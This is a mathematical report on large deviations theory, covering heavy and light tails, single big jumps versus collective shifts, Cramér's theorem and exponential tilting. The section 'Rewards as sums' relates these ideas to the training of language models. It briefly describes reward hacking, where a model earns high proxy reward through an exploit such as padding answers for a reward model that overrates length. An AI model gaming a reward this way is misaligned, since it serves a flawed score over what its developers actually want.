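# Many Small Deviations or One Big Jump: How Rare High Sums Arise, and What This Says About Gains in Reward

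## Two ways a sum can become unusually large

Large deviations theory is the branch of probability that studies how improbable rare events are and what they look like when they happen. One of its oldest subjects is the sum of many random quantities. Such a sum usually lands near its expected value. When it lands far above, the excess over the expected value can come from most of the terms being somewhat larger than usual, or from one enormous term while the rest are ordinary. Which is more likely depends mainly on how fast the probability of very large values falls off for a single term.

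In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, the Caltech computer scientist Adam Wierman illustrates the difference with a class of fifty students. Suppose a lecturer asks the students for their heights and Instagram follower counts, then adds up each set of answers. The heights total about 300 feet and the followers 1,025,000, both of which are high. Many students are probably a little over six feet tall, whereas the follower total probably comes from one celebrity with about a million followers and forty-nine other students with about 500 each.

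Simple arithmetic shows why the guesses differ. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, put the average American man at 5 feet 9 inches and note that few people's heights differ from the average by more than 10 inches. Fifty men of average height would measure 287.5 feet end to end, so a total of 300 feet is an excess of 12.5 feet. The class would reach that total if each student were three inches taller than average, but if one student accounted for the whole excess, he would have to be more than 18 feet tall. Accounts with a million followers, however, are unusual but do exist, and finding one student with such an account in a lecture room would be less surprising than finding fifty students with 20,000 followers each.

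Wierman calls the pattern in the heights a "conspiracy" and the pattern in the followers a "catastrophe". The probabilist Chang-Han Rhee uses the same names in *On Heavy-Tailed Rare Event Analysis*, describing a conspiracy as everything going wrong and a catastrophe as a few disasters causing the damage. Since a high sum may be good news, this report uses more neutral terms. A rare high sum is a *collective deviation* if it arises because all the terms shift moderately, and a *single big jump* if it arises because one term is enormous and the rest are ordinary. Cramér's theorem covers the first pattern, and the single-big-jump principle covers the second.

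### Light tails and heavy tails

The *tail* of a random quantity X is the probability that X exceeds x, as a function of x, for large x. Four distributions cover most of what matters about tails. The Gaussian density falls like exp(−x²/2), so each further unit reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. The exponential distribution with mean 1 has the tail exp(−x), so each further unit multiplies the probability by the same factor, about 0.37. A *stretched exponential* has a tail that falls like exp(−x^α) with α between 0 and 1, such as exp(−√x) when α = ½. In *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables*, Gantert, Prochno and Tuchel (2026) list "Weibull-like" and "semi-exponential" as other names for it and note that its tail still falls faster than any inverse power of x. The Pareto distribution has a tail that is an inverse power, such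 as 1/x² for x above 1.

Researchers use "heavy-tailed" loosely, and Nair and colleagues warn that five communities are likely to give five different definitions. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential distribution. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on the *moment-generating function*, M(θ), which is the expected value of exp(θX). A distribution is heavy-tailed if M(θ) is infinite for every positive θ, and *light-tailed* if M(θ) is finite for some positive θ. The logarithm of M(θ), written Λ(θ), is used later.

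The two tests agree because M(θ) is finite only when the tail falls fast enough to offset the exponentially growing weight exp(θx). If the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−μx) for some positive μ, this holds whenever θ is smaller than μ. Conversely, values of X above x contribute at least exp(θx) · P(X > x) to M(θ), so if M(θ) is finite, P(X > x) is at most M(θ) · exp(−θx), an exponential bound on the tail. Heavy-tailed distributions have no such bound, so the standard methods for bounding the probability of a high sum, which start from this inequality, give no useful result for them.

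| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 100 | Moment-generating function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0 and variance 1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ | exp(θ²/2), finite for every θ |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1/(1 − θ), finite for θ below 1 |
| Stretched exponential, tail exp(−√x) | 0.04 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | infinite for every positive θ |
| Pareto, tail 1/x² | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | infinite for every positive θ |

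The Pareto distribution in the table is less likely than the stretched exponential to exceed 10 but more likely to exceed 100. Moderate values can give the wrong impression of how heavy a tail is, because heaviness depends on the far end of the distribution. A heavy-tailed distribution can still have a finite variance. The stretched exponential is an example, since its mean, variance and all higher moments are finite. The Pareto distribution with tail 1/x² has a finite mean but an infinite variance.

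The single big jump is characteristic of a narrower class, the *subexponential* distributions. A distribution of positive quantities is subexponential if, for two independent copies, the probability that their sum exceeds x, divided by the probability that one copy exceeds x, approaches 2 as x grows. The chance that at least one of the two copies exceeds a very large x is also about twice the chance for one copy, so the sum exceeds x about as often as its larger term does. By contrast, the sum of two independent exponential variables with mean 1 exceeds x with probability (1 + x) · exp(−x). At x = 100 this is 101 times the probability for one of them, and nearly all of it comes from cases in which neither variable exceeds 100 alone. Wierman places the Pareto, the lognormal (a quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian) and the heavy-tailed Weibull, a stretched exponential, in the subexponential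 class. Statisticians also use "sub-exponential", usually with a hyphen, for a class of light-tailed distributions, which is nearly the opposite meaning.

### The cost of a large term

A simple calculation explains most of the contrast. If a single term has density exp(−c(x)) at the value x, then c(x) is the negative logarithm of that density and is larger for rarer values. The densities of independent terms multiply, so their values of c add. Of all the ways n terms can reach a given total, the one with the highest joint density is therefore the one with the smallest sum of c values.

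The shape of c determines how to divide the total among the terms so that their combined c is smallest. If c is convex (curves upward), each further unit in a term adds more to c than the one before, so an equal split is best. If c is concave, each further unit adds less than the one before, so the next unit should always go to the term that is already largest, which puts the whole total on one term.

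Ten terms can total 100 if each is 10, or if one is 100 and the rest are zero. Suppose each term's negative log density is x²/2, as for a Gaussian, plus a normalizing constant that is the same for both arrangements and can be ignored. The negative log densities then add up to 10 × 50 = 500 for the equal split and 100²/2 = 5,000 for the single large term, so the joint density is higher at the equal split by a factor of exp(4,500). If the negative log density is √x instead, again ignoring the constant, the totals are 10√10, or about 31.6, for the equal split and 10 for the single large term. The joint density is then higher for the single large term, by a factor of about 2.5 billion.

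The exponential distribution is exactly on the boundary between the two patterns. With rate 1, its density at x is e^(−x), so every division of 100 among ten independent positive terms has the same joint density, e^(−100), which favors neither pattern.

Frisch and Sornette (1997), in *Extreme deviations and applications*, made this argument rigorous for a fixed number of terms n as the total x grows without limit. They showed that for convex costs meeting some further conditions on curvature, the terms cluster around x/n, which they call "democratic" behaviour, and the density of the sum is roughly exp(−n · c(x/n)), as the equal split suggests. The terms scatter around x/n by an amount of the order of one divided by the square root of the curvature of c at that point. For the standard Gaussian the curvature is 1 everywhere, so ten terms that add up to 100 will each lie within a unit or two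 of 10. The result does not cover the exponential distribution, because its cost is a straight line and has no curvature to hold the terms together. For power laws, whose cost grows like log x and is concave, Frisch and Sornette note that one term dominates the sum.

The switch is easiest to see with two terms. The Weibull family has tails of the form exp(−x^k), which are heavy when k is below 1, exponential when k = 1, and light when k is above 1. Klar (2024), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, describes a result of Foss and colleagues about the share that the first of two such terms contributes to a given total. As the total grows, this share approaches one half if k is above 1. If k is below 1, it approaches either zero or one, with equal probability, because either term may be the large one. If k = 1, the share remains equally likely to be any fraction between zero and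 one, however large the total.

The single-jump explanation holds only if nothing limits the size of a jump. Rhee considers an insurer whose claims follow a power law and who has bought reinsurance, so that no claim can cost the insurer more than a fixed amount b. If ruin requires a loss of a, and a is larger than b, one claim can't cause it. Ruin then most likely comes from the smallest number of large claims that can add up to a, which is a/b rounded up (three in Rhee's illustration). The cost argument gives the same answer, because a concave cost is lowest when the sum is concentrated in as few terms as the cap allows. For light-tailed claims, Rhee finds that the reinsurance makes no difference, because ruin comes from many moderate claims, none of them near the cap.

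The cost is a guide that can mislead if taken too literally. It compares the height of the joint density at two points, whereas a probability adds up the density over a whole region, and a region with a lower peak may be much larger. For example, a positive quantity whose density is proportional to exp(−√x) has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 9, so ten of them add up to 60 on average, with a standard deviation of about 29. A total of 100 is only about 1.4 standard deviations above that average, so it is not rare, and it can occur without any very large term, despite what the factor of 2.5 billion seems to imply. The comparison is more reliable for larger totals. For a total of 10,000, the split has a cost of 316 and the single jump a cost of 100, and the ordinary variation of ten terms cannot make up a difference that large.

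The idealised jump also oversimplifies by setting the other nine terms to zero. In the real pattern, which *The large and moderate deviations approach in geometric functional analysis* (2024) describes for stretched exponentials, one variable becomes large while all the others have their normal size. The large term therefore has to add only the excess to its own ordinary value. Later theorems make these statements exact and establish what happens when the number of terms grows along with the total.

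### Rewards as sums

The same question arises in the training of AI models. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more probable. The score often comes from a *reward model*, a second neural network trained on human judgments to predict which outputs people will prefer. The *policy* is the probability distribution over outputs of the model in training, and the *base policy* is that of the model from which training started. To keep the policy close to the base policy, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score in proportion to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between them. This is the average, over outputs drawn from the policy, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under the base policy. It is measured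 in nats and is zero if the two distributions are the same. A policy that produces only the top-scoring thousandth of the base policy's outputs, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The penalty therefore grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that are rarer under the base policy.

Training optimises a score, the *proxy reward*, which imperfectly measures what its designers want, the *true quality*. The *error* is the difference between the two, so proxy reward equals true quality plus error. An output with an exceptionally high proxy reward is therefore a rare high sum, and the excess may come from true quality, error, or both. If it is nearly all error, the model may have found an *exploit*, a behaviour that earns much proxy reward with little or no true quality, such as padding answers for a reward model that overrates length. When a score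 adds up many separate ratings, a gain may likewise come from a small improvement on all of them or a huge one on a single rating. The arithmetic of ten identical, independent terms does not carry over directly to either case. For example, quality and error may have very different tails and need not be independent of each other.

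## Cramér's theorem and the price of a rare average

The cost argument compares the heights of a joint density for a fixed number of terms. Cramér's theorem gives the probability itself, to leading order, when the number of terms grows and the required total grows in proportion. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent draws from one distribution with mean μ, let S be their sum, and let a be a number above μ. By the law of large numbers, the chance of an average of at least a shrinks to zero as n grows. By Cramér's theorem, it shrinks like this:

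P(S ≥ na) ≈ exp(−n · I(a)), where I(a) = sup over θ of [θa − Λ(θ)]

The supremum (sup) is the largest value the bracket reaches as θ varies, or its least upper bound if there is no largest value. As before, Λ(θ) is the logarithm of the moment-generating function M(θ). The function I is the *rate function*, which measures how quickly the chance shrinks as the number of draws grows. If I(a) is 0.1, every ten further draws divide the chance by about e.

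Here, ≈ means that −(1/n) · log P(S ≥ na) approaches I(a) as n grows, so the two sides can still differ by a factor that changes more slowly than exponentially, such as 1/√n.

The chance that n draws average at least a can't fall faster than exponentially in n. *A short proof of Cramér's theorem in R* (Cerf and Petit, 2010) builds the reason into its proof. If the first m draws average at least a, and the next n draws do too, then all m + n draws together average at least a. The chance for m + n draws is therefore at least the product of the chances for m and for n. So −log P(S ≥ na) grows at most in proportion to n, provided that a single draw can reach a. It can grow more slowly, as it does with heavy tails.

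### What Cramér proved in 1938

Harald Cramér was a Swedish mathematician who worked on insurance throughout his life, and an insurer's total loss is a sum of many claims. He published his theorem in French in 1938, in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, which the physicist Hugo Touchette translated into English in 2018. The central limit theorem already showed that the sum of n claims is approximately Gaussian, but only for deviations of order √n. In recollections that Touchette quotes, Cramér explained that for risk problems he also needed to know how large the error of this approximation was. An insurer's ruin may involve an excess of order n, where the error can be enormous.

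Cramér assumed that M(θ) is finite for every θ in some interval around zero. He called this Condition A, now known as Cramér's condition. For deviations of order n he added Condition B, that at least part of the distribution has a density, which excludes coin tosses. Under these conditions he proved a more precise estimate than the modern theorem gives. The chance of such a deviation is exp(−n · I(a)) divided by √n, times a series b₀ + b₁/n + …, and he calculated b₀.

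Chernoff removed the need for a density in 1952, according to Cerf and Petit. Their version places no condition on the distribution.

### The upper bound

The previous section's exponential bound on a single tail was a case of Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity Y reaches y by E[Y]/y. Applied directly to a sum of positive terms, the inequality gives only μ/a, which does not shrink as n grows. Applying it to exp(θS) instead gives an exponential bound in four steps.

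1. For any positive θ, S is at least na exactly when exp(θS) is at least exp(θna).
2. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most E[exp(θS)] · exp(−θna).
3. Since the draws are independent, E[exp(θS)] is the product of n identical factors, M(θ)ⁿ.
4. Writing M(θ) as exp(Λ(θ)) and collecting terms gives P(S ≥ na) ≤ exp(−n · [θa − Λ(θ)]).

This bound holds for every n and every positive θ, but some values of θ give a much better bound than others. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, Λ(θ) is −log(1 − θ). If a = 2, the bracket is about 0.095 at θ = 0.1 and 0.307 at θ = 0.5, but −0.50 at θ = 0.9, where the bound is greater than 1 and so useless.

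Some positive θ makes the bracket positive if M(θ) is finite on some interval to the right of zero. *Lecture 3. Large Deviations*, a set of MIT course notes, shows this by taking a derivative at zero. The bracket is zero at θ = 0 and its slope there is a − μ, which is positive, so the bracket is positive for small enough positive θ. Choosing the θ that maximizes the bracket gives the bound exp(−n · I(a)).

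The theorem takes the supremum over all θ, while the bound requires θ > 0, but the two suprema are equal when a > μ. Jensen's inequality gives Λ(θ) ≥ θμ, so θa − Λ(θ) is at most θ(a − μ), which is negative when θ is negative.

The best θ solves Λ′(θ) = a. Λ is convex, so θa − Λ(θ) is concave in θ and peaks where its slope, a − Λ′(θ), is zero. Λ′ equals μ at θ = 0 and rises from there, so a larger a requires a larger θ. For a few light-tailed distributions, Λ′ never reaches a, so no θ solves the equation. Cramér's original theorem excludes such values of a, which a later section covers.

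The solution θ is also the slope of the rate function at a, so raising the required total by one unit multiplies the chance of reaching it by roughly exp(−θ). For the exponential distribution, θ = 1 − 1/a. At a = 2, θ is ½, and each further unit multiplies the chance by about 0.61. For very large a, θ approaches 1, and the factor falls to about 0.37, the same as for a single exponential draw.

### The lower bound

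With only an upper bound, the true probability could be far smaller. The central limit theorem does not directly give a lower bound, because it is accurate only near the mean. If the average a is a fixed distance above μ, the number of standard deviations between the total na and its mean grows in proportion to √n, so na moves further from the region where the Gaussian approximation is reliable.

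The remedy, which Cramér took from a 1932 paper by Fredrik Esscher, is to move the mean. *Exponential tilting* multiplies the density of a single draw at x by exp(θx) and divides by M(θ), so that the total probability is again one. The tilted distribution gives more weight to large values, and its mean is Λ′(θ). With the θ that solves Λ′(θ) = a, an average of a is exactly what the tilted draws produce typically, and the central limit theorem applies to them where it is accurate. (The next section shows that the tilted distribution also describes a single draw once the average is known to be high.)

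It remains to convert a probability under the tilted distribution into one under the original. The original joint density of n draws equals the tilted joint density times M(θ)ⁿ · exp(−θS). Consider only the outcomes in which S lies between na and na + b√n, for some positive b. In that window exp(−θS) is at least exp(−θna − θb√n), which gives the inequality in Poisat's lecture notes:

P(S ≥ na) ≥ exp(−n · I(a)) · exp(−θb√n) · P_θ(na ≤ S ≤ na + b√n)

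P_θ is the probability under tilting. The first factor is the one in the upper bound. The second shrinks, but only exponentially in √n, so its logarithm divided by n tends to zero. The third approaches a positive constant by the central limit theorem, since the window starts at the tilted mean and its width is a fixed number of standard deviations. The two bounds therefore have the same exponent, which proves the theorem when the best θ exists.

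*The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) reaches the same result without tilting. It obtains I(a) as the smallest KL divergence from the original distribution to any distribution with a mean of at least a. This form matters later for training.

### The Gaussian, the exponential and a coin

For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², Λ(θ) is σ²θ²/2. Setting the derivative σ²θ equal to a gives θ = a/σ², and substituting this into the bracket gives

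I(a) = a²/σ² − a²/(2σ²) = a²/(2σ²).

For the exponential distribution with mean 1, θ = 1 − 1/a makes θa equal to a − 1 and Λ(θ) equal to log a, so

I(a) = a − 1 − log a.

At a = 2 this is 0.307. For 100 draws, the theorem estimates the chance of an average of at least 2 as exp(−30.7), or about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. The exact probability is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the estimate is too high by a factor of about 26. An overestimate is expected because the expression is also an upper bound.

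Cramér's first coefficient accounts for almost all of the difference. For averages, his leading correction is 1/(θ · s · √(2πn)), where s is the standard deviation of a tilted draw. Tilting the exponential distribution by θ = ½ gives another exponential distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so the correction is 1/√(200π), or 0.040. The corrected estimate is 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵, within about 2% of the exact value. The lower bound is also reasonably close. With a window from 200 to 202, the tilted probability is about 0.04 and the extra factor is exp(−1), so the chance is at least 7 × 10⁻¹⁶.

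Near the mean, Cramér's theorem agrees with the central limit theorem. In *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*, Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025) show that the curvature of the rate function at the mean is one divided by the variance, so I(a) is close to (a − μ)²/(2σ²) there, which is the exponent of the Gaussian approximation. They also find that, further from the mean, the rate function of the exponential distribution departs from this parabola and becomes nearly a straight line.

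| Required average a | I(a), exponential with mean 1 | Gaussian exponent (a − 1)²/2 | Factor between the two estimates at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0047 | 0.005 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.095 | 0.125 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.5 | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| 3 | 0.901 | 2 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

In every row the Gaussian exponent gives the smaller chance, because the exponential distribution has a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian with the same variance. For a distribution with a thinner tail, the Gaussian exponent can give the larger chance. A fair coin, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, has the rate function a · log(2a) + (1 − a) · log(2(1 − a)). At a = 1, when every toss is heads, this equals log 2, which gives the exact probability, 2⁻ⁿ.

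Getting 100 heads in 100 fair coin tosses is ten standard deviations above the mean, and so is a total of 200 from 100 exponential draws with mean 1. The Gaussian approximation therefore gives the same probability of reaching either total, about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. The true probabilities are 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ for the coin and 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the exponential draws. The mean and variance are enough to predict ordinary fluctuations, but the probability of a rare average depends on the whole distribution.

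Cramér also showed that the relative error of the Gaussian approximation vanishes in the limit if x, the number of standard deviations from the mean, grows more slowly than n^(1/6), which is only 10 for a million draws. At about that distance, the true chance is roughly exp(c₀x³/√n) times the Gaussian one, where c₀ is a sixth of the skewness (a measure of asymmetry) and equals ⅓ for the exponential distribution. For a million exponential draws at x = 10, the average is only 1.01, but the true chance is already about 1.4 times the Gaussian value.

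The Gaussian approximation holds over a wider range of x for the logarithm of the chance than for the chance itself. Under both of his conditions, Cramér found that it gives the correct leading term of the logarithm as long as x grows more slowly than √n. When the required average is a fixed distance above the mean, x grows in proportion to √n, and the Gaussian exponent is generally wrong. For exponential draws with a = 2, the true exponent is 61% of the Gaussian one, however large n is.

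Cramér's theorem describes a limit, but it is often useful for modest n. Smith (2025), in *Subleading-order theory for condensation transitions in large deviations*, computed the exact distribution of the sum of 31 draws from a light-tailed density that falls like exp(−x^1.5). The prediction from the rate function, multiplied by a simple normalizing factor, matched it very well.

### Heavy tails and a rate of zero

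Both bounds require a positive θ at which M(θ) is finite, and a heavy-tailed distribution has none. Λ(θ) is therefore infinite for every positive θ, so θa − Λ(θ) is minus infinity. For a above the mean, the earlier inequality shows that θa − Λ(θ) is negative for every negative θ. At θ = 0 the expression is zero, so the supremum is zero and I(a) = 0 for every a above the mean.

Cramér's theorem still holds for heavy-tailed draws, since Cerf and Petit's version covers any distribution of real-valued draws. In this case, −(1/n) · log P(S ≥ na) tends to zero. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) interprets a zero limit as a probability that decays more slowly than exp(−cn) for every positive c. So a high average becomes less likely as draws are added, but the theorem doesn't show how much less likely, or whether an average of 3 is rarer than an average of 30.

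Very different probabilities are consistent with a rate function of zero. The Pareto distribution with tail 1/x² and the stretched exponential with tail exp(−√x), both from the previous section, have a mean of 2 and a rate function of zero at 3. For power-law tails, *Asymmetric scaling in large deviations for rare values* (2019) derives a decay that is only a power of n, and in the Pareto case the chance of an average of at least 3 is about 1/n when n is large. For the stretched exponential, a theorem in *The large and moderate deviations approach in geometric functional analysis* gives exp(−√n) to leading order in the exponent. At n = 10,000, the Pareto probability is about one in ten thousand, while the leading term for the stretched exponential is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

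Even simple distributions can have a rate of zero. Ferré (2022), in *A subexponential version of Cramér's theorem*, considers a standard Gaussian raised to a power p, with the sign kept. Up to p = 2, the tail is light enough for Cramér's theorem to give a useful rate. Above 2, which includes the cube of a Gaussian, M(θ) is infinite for every positive θ and the rate is zero. Ferré also points out that the probability of a rare high average decays exponentially with the number of terms if and only if some exponential moment is finite.

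The failure may affect only one side of the mean. However heavy its upper tail, a positive quantity has a finite M(θ) for every negative θ, because exp(θx) is at most 1. Smith notes that for positive draws with a stretched-exponential tail, the theorem keeps its usual form below the mean. An unusually low average is exponentially unlikely in n, because no single draw can pull the average down very far, but an unusually high average is not.

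A cap on the size of each draw restores a positive rate, because a bounded quantity has a finite M(θ) for every θ, but that rate may be very small. Suppose the Pareto variable with tail 1/x² is capped at 1,000, so that every larger value becomes 1,000. Only about one draw in a thousand then has to hit the cap to raise the average from 2 to 3, and the probability of that many hits implies that I(3) is at most about 0.006. At that rate, it takes about 170 more draws to divide the chance of such a high average by e, compared with about three for the exponential distribution at twice its mean. The rate falls towards zero as the cap rises, so for a quantity with a high but finite maximum, the exponential decay may only become visible at sample sizes too large to collect in practice.

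## What one draw looks like when the average is known to be high

In the proof of Cramér's theorem, exponential tilting was a device for calculating a probability. The tilted distribution also describes something observable. Suppose an observer learns that a long run of light-tailed draws averaged at least a, which is above the mean μ, and learns nothing else about them. According to the *Gibbs conditioning principle*, a single draw from that run follows, in the limit of a long run, the tilted distribution with mean a. If p(x) is the original density, then as n grows

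density of one draw at x, given S ≥ na → exp(θx) · p(x) / M(θ), where Λ′(θ) = a

Any fixed number of draws, such as the first five, also become independent in the limit, each with this density. This form of the principle requires identically distributed draws and an average that some tilt can reach. Later sections relax both conditions.

The name comes from statistical mechanics, where the draws are particles and the total is their energy. Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, trace the problem to 1922, when Darwin and Fowler derived the distribution of energy in a large system of particles with a given total. Lanford treated it as a problem about conditional distributions in 1973. Van Campenhout and Cover extended the result to exact averages far from the mean. They also allowed conditioning on the average of any suitable function h(x), in which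 case the tilt is exp(θh(x)) and the draws need not be numbers. In one of their examples, the velocities of gas particles are initially uniform over a cube. Once an observer learns the particles' average squared speed, the velocity of one particle follows a Gaussian cut off at the sides of the cube.

Csiszár's *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984) gives a more general version, which describes the joint distribution of the draws when their observed frequencies lie in a given convex set. In 1996, Dembo and Zeitouni gave explicit error rates for groups of draws whose size grows with n but remains a small fraction of the n draws.

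### A die that averages 4.5

The standard example is a die, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes popularized. A fair die averages 3.5, but suppose a long series of rolls averaged 4.5. The tilt multiplies the probability of face i by exp(θi), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. A mean of 4.5 requires θ = 0.371, which makes each face 1.45 times as likely as the face below it. The probability of a six roughly doubles, from 0.167 to 0.347, and the probability of a one falls to 0.054.

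Other distributions also have a mean of 4.5. The increase over a fair die's mean of 3.5 could come entirely from extra sixes, or the die could never land on one or two.

| Distribution with mean 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | KL divergence from a fair die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 0.178 |
| Extra sixes only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.294 |
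| No ones or twos | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.405 |

The tilted distribution has the smallest KL divergence of the three, and of all distributions with a mean of at least 4.5. In general, tilting a distribution to raise its mean to a given value produces the smallest KL divergence from the original of any distribution with at least that mean.

To see why, let P be the original distribution, Q the tilted one with mean a, and R any distribution with a mean of at least a. The ratio of R to P is the ratio of R to Q times the ratio of Q to P, and the logarithm of the latter at x is θx − Λ(θ). Averaging the logarithms under R gives

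KL(R, P) = KL(R, Q) + θ · (mean of R) − Λ(θ)

Since θ is positive and the mean of R is at least a, the last two terms add up to at least θa − Λ(θ), which is the rate function I(a). So KL(R, P) is at least I(a) + KL(R, Q). The divergence of Q from P is exactly I(a), and every other candidate has a larger divergence from P.

When the mean of R is exactly a, the divergences add, so Yu compares this relation to Pythagoras' theorem. In the table, the tilted die is 0.178 nats from the fair die, and the die with no ones or twos is 0.227 nats from the tilted die. The sum, 0.405 nats, is the divergence of the die with no ones or twos from the fair die.

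When the original distribution is uniform, as for a fair die, the KL divergence is a constant minus the entropy, so the tilted distribution also has the greatest entropy among distributions with the same mean. The title of the 2015 Tel Aviv University lecture notes *The least unlikely way maximizes entropy* summarizes this idea.

### Counting the sequences

*Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* (Csiszár, Cover and Choi, 1987) proves by counting that a high average selects the distribution with the smallest KL divergence, when draws have finitely many possible values. For a die, the argument goes as follows.

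1. Summarise n rolls by the frequency of each face. Each of the six counts lies between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)⁶ possible sets of frequencies. This number grows only like a power of n.
2. The probability that n rolls show a particular set of frequencies R is exp(−n · KL(R, P)), up to a factor that also changes only like a power of n. With a fair die all sequences are equally likely, so this probability simply reflects how many sequences have those frequencies.
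3. Of all frequencies with a mean of at least a, the tilted ones have the smallest KL divergence, I(a). Frequencies that differ from them by more than some fixed amount have a divergence of at least I(a) + δ, for some positive δ. Together they have a probability of at most (n + 1)⁶ · exp(−n · (I(a) + δ)), whereas the high average itself has a probability of roughly exp(−n · I(a)). The ratio tends to zero, so given a high average, the observed frequencies are almost certainly close to the tilted distribution.
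4. Once the frequencies are fixed, every order of the rolls is equally likely. The first five rolls are therefore like five cards dealt from a pack of n cards with those frequencies. Removing a few cards from a large pack hardly changes it, so the five rolls are nearly independent and each has nearly the tilted distribution.

The third step is decisive even when the difference in divergence looks small. The divergence of the die with no ones or twos is 0.227 nats per roll higher than that of the tilted die, so each additional hundred rolls makes its frequencies about seven billion times rarer relative to the tilted die's, apart from slowly changing factors.

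Van Campenhout and Cover use a different argument, which shows why the tilt from Cramér's theorem reappears. Tilting multiplies the probability of every sequence with total na by the same factor, exp(θna)/M(θ)ⁿ, so the relative probabilities of those sequences do not change. Given the total, a single draw therefore has the same distribution whether the run came from the original distribution or the tilted one. Long runs from the tilted distribution usually have an average near a, so learning that the average is a reveals almost nothing about any one draw, and its distribution remains approximately the tilted one.

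This argument fixes the average at exactly a, which requires some regularity in the possible values. For example, if a draw can only be 0, π or 5, an average of exactly π is possible only if every draw is π, because π is irrational. Without this problem, "exactly a" and "at least a" lead to the same limit, since a run that exceeds a high threshold usually exceeds it by little. When 100 exponential draws with mean 1 total at least 200, they typically exceed 200 by only about 2.

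### One hundred exponential draws with twice their usual average

The tilted distribution here is the exponential distribution with mean 2, as in the previous section. Van Campenhout and Cover also derive the exact density of one draw when the total is fixed. For 100 draws with a total of 200, it implies that a draw exceeds x with probability (1 − x/200)⁹⁹.

| Probability that one draw exceeds | 2 | 5 | 10 |
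|---|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 0.135 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |
| Exact, given a total of 200 | 0.370 | 0.082 | 0.0062 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.368 | 0.082 | 0.0067 |

Yu's proof bounds the remaining error for every n. The KL divergence between the true distribution of one draw, given an average of at least a, and the tilted distribution is at most −(1/n) · log P(S ≥ na) − I(a). For 100 draws, the probability of an average of at least 2 is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ (from the previous section), so the bound is 0.340 − 0.307, or 0.033 nats. This equals the natural log of 26, the factor by which Cramér's estimate was too high, divided by the number of draws.

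The largest of the 100 draws is typically near 10, about 5% of the total. Its share is about the same in an ordinary run, where the largest draw is about 5 and the total is about 100. For exponential draws, the shares do not depend on the total, so doubling the average doubles the draws without giving any of them a greater share.

When there are two exponential draws, one often supplies most of a large total, but the chance that one of 100 draws supplies at least half of a given total is 100/2⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸. This is because almost all the ways of dividing a total among many draws give each draw a small share.

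### The shift per draw does not vanish

When all the terms shift a little, each shift is small only relative to the total. In the example, each exponential draw gains 1 on average, which is 0.5% of the total and would be one part in two million with a million draws. However long the run, this gain doubles the draw's mean and makes the draw 12 times as likely to exceed 5. The KL divergence per draw approaches 0.307 nats, rather than zero, as the number of draws grows.

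For ordinary fluctuations, the shift vanishes as n grows. If the total of 10,000 exponential draws is two standard deviations above its mean, the average is only 1.02 and θ is about 0.02. With a million draws, two standard deviations give an average of 1.002, and the tilt is ten times weaker. But if the required average stays a fixed distance above μ, θ is the same for every n.

The effect of the shift depends on the original distribution. For a Gaussian with variance 1, multiplying the density by exp(θx) moves the curve to the right by θ without changing its shape. Van Campenhout and Cover show that a single draw, given an average of exactly a, is Gaussian with mean a and variance 1 − 1/n. An exponential distribution is stretched, so its standard deviation doubles when its mean doubles. The tilted die's distribution is narrower than the original, with a standard deviation of 1.52 instead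 of 1.71, because the faces stop at six.

The draws in a collective deviation therefore need not contribute equally. The largest tenth of them supplies a tenth of the excess when a Gaussian shifts, but about a third when an exponential distribution with mean 1 stretches.

### How many draws the principle describes at once

The draws in the whole run cannot all be independent, because when the total is fixed, one draw can be larger only if the others are smaller in total. This gives every pair of draws a correlation of −1/(n − 1), which is negligible for two of 100 draws but adds up in larger groups. With the exponential total fixed at 200, the sum of the first 50 draws has a standard deviation of about 10, compared with 14 for 50 independent draws from the tilted distribution.

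Broniatowski and Caron (2012), in *Long runs under a conditional limit distribution*, describe much longer groups of draws by adjusting the tilt after each draw. They set the new tilt's mean to the average that the remaining draws must have to reach the total, and they add small corrections to its location and spread. The approximation works for groups that include nearly the whole run, as long as the number of draws left over grows without limit. In a test with 1,000 exponential draws, it gave the joint density of the first 800 with a relative error below about 100%, which is accurate for a density in 800 dimensions because small errors in each factor multiply.

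### When the required average also grows

So far, a has stayed fixed while n grew. Frisch and Sornette instead fixed the number of draws and let the total grow, and found that the draws cluster around an equal share of the total. Broniatowski and several co-authors have studied the cases in between, where the required average aₙ increases with the number of draws.

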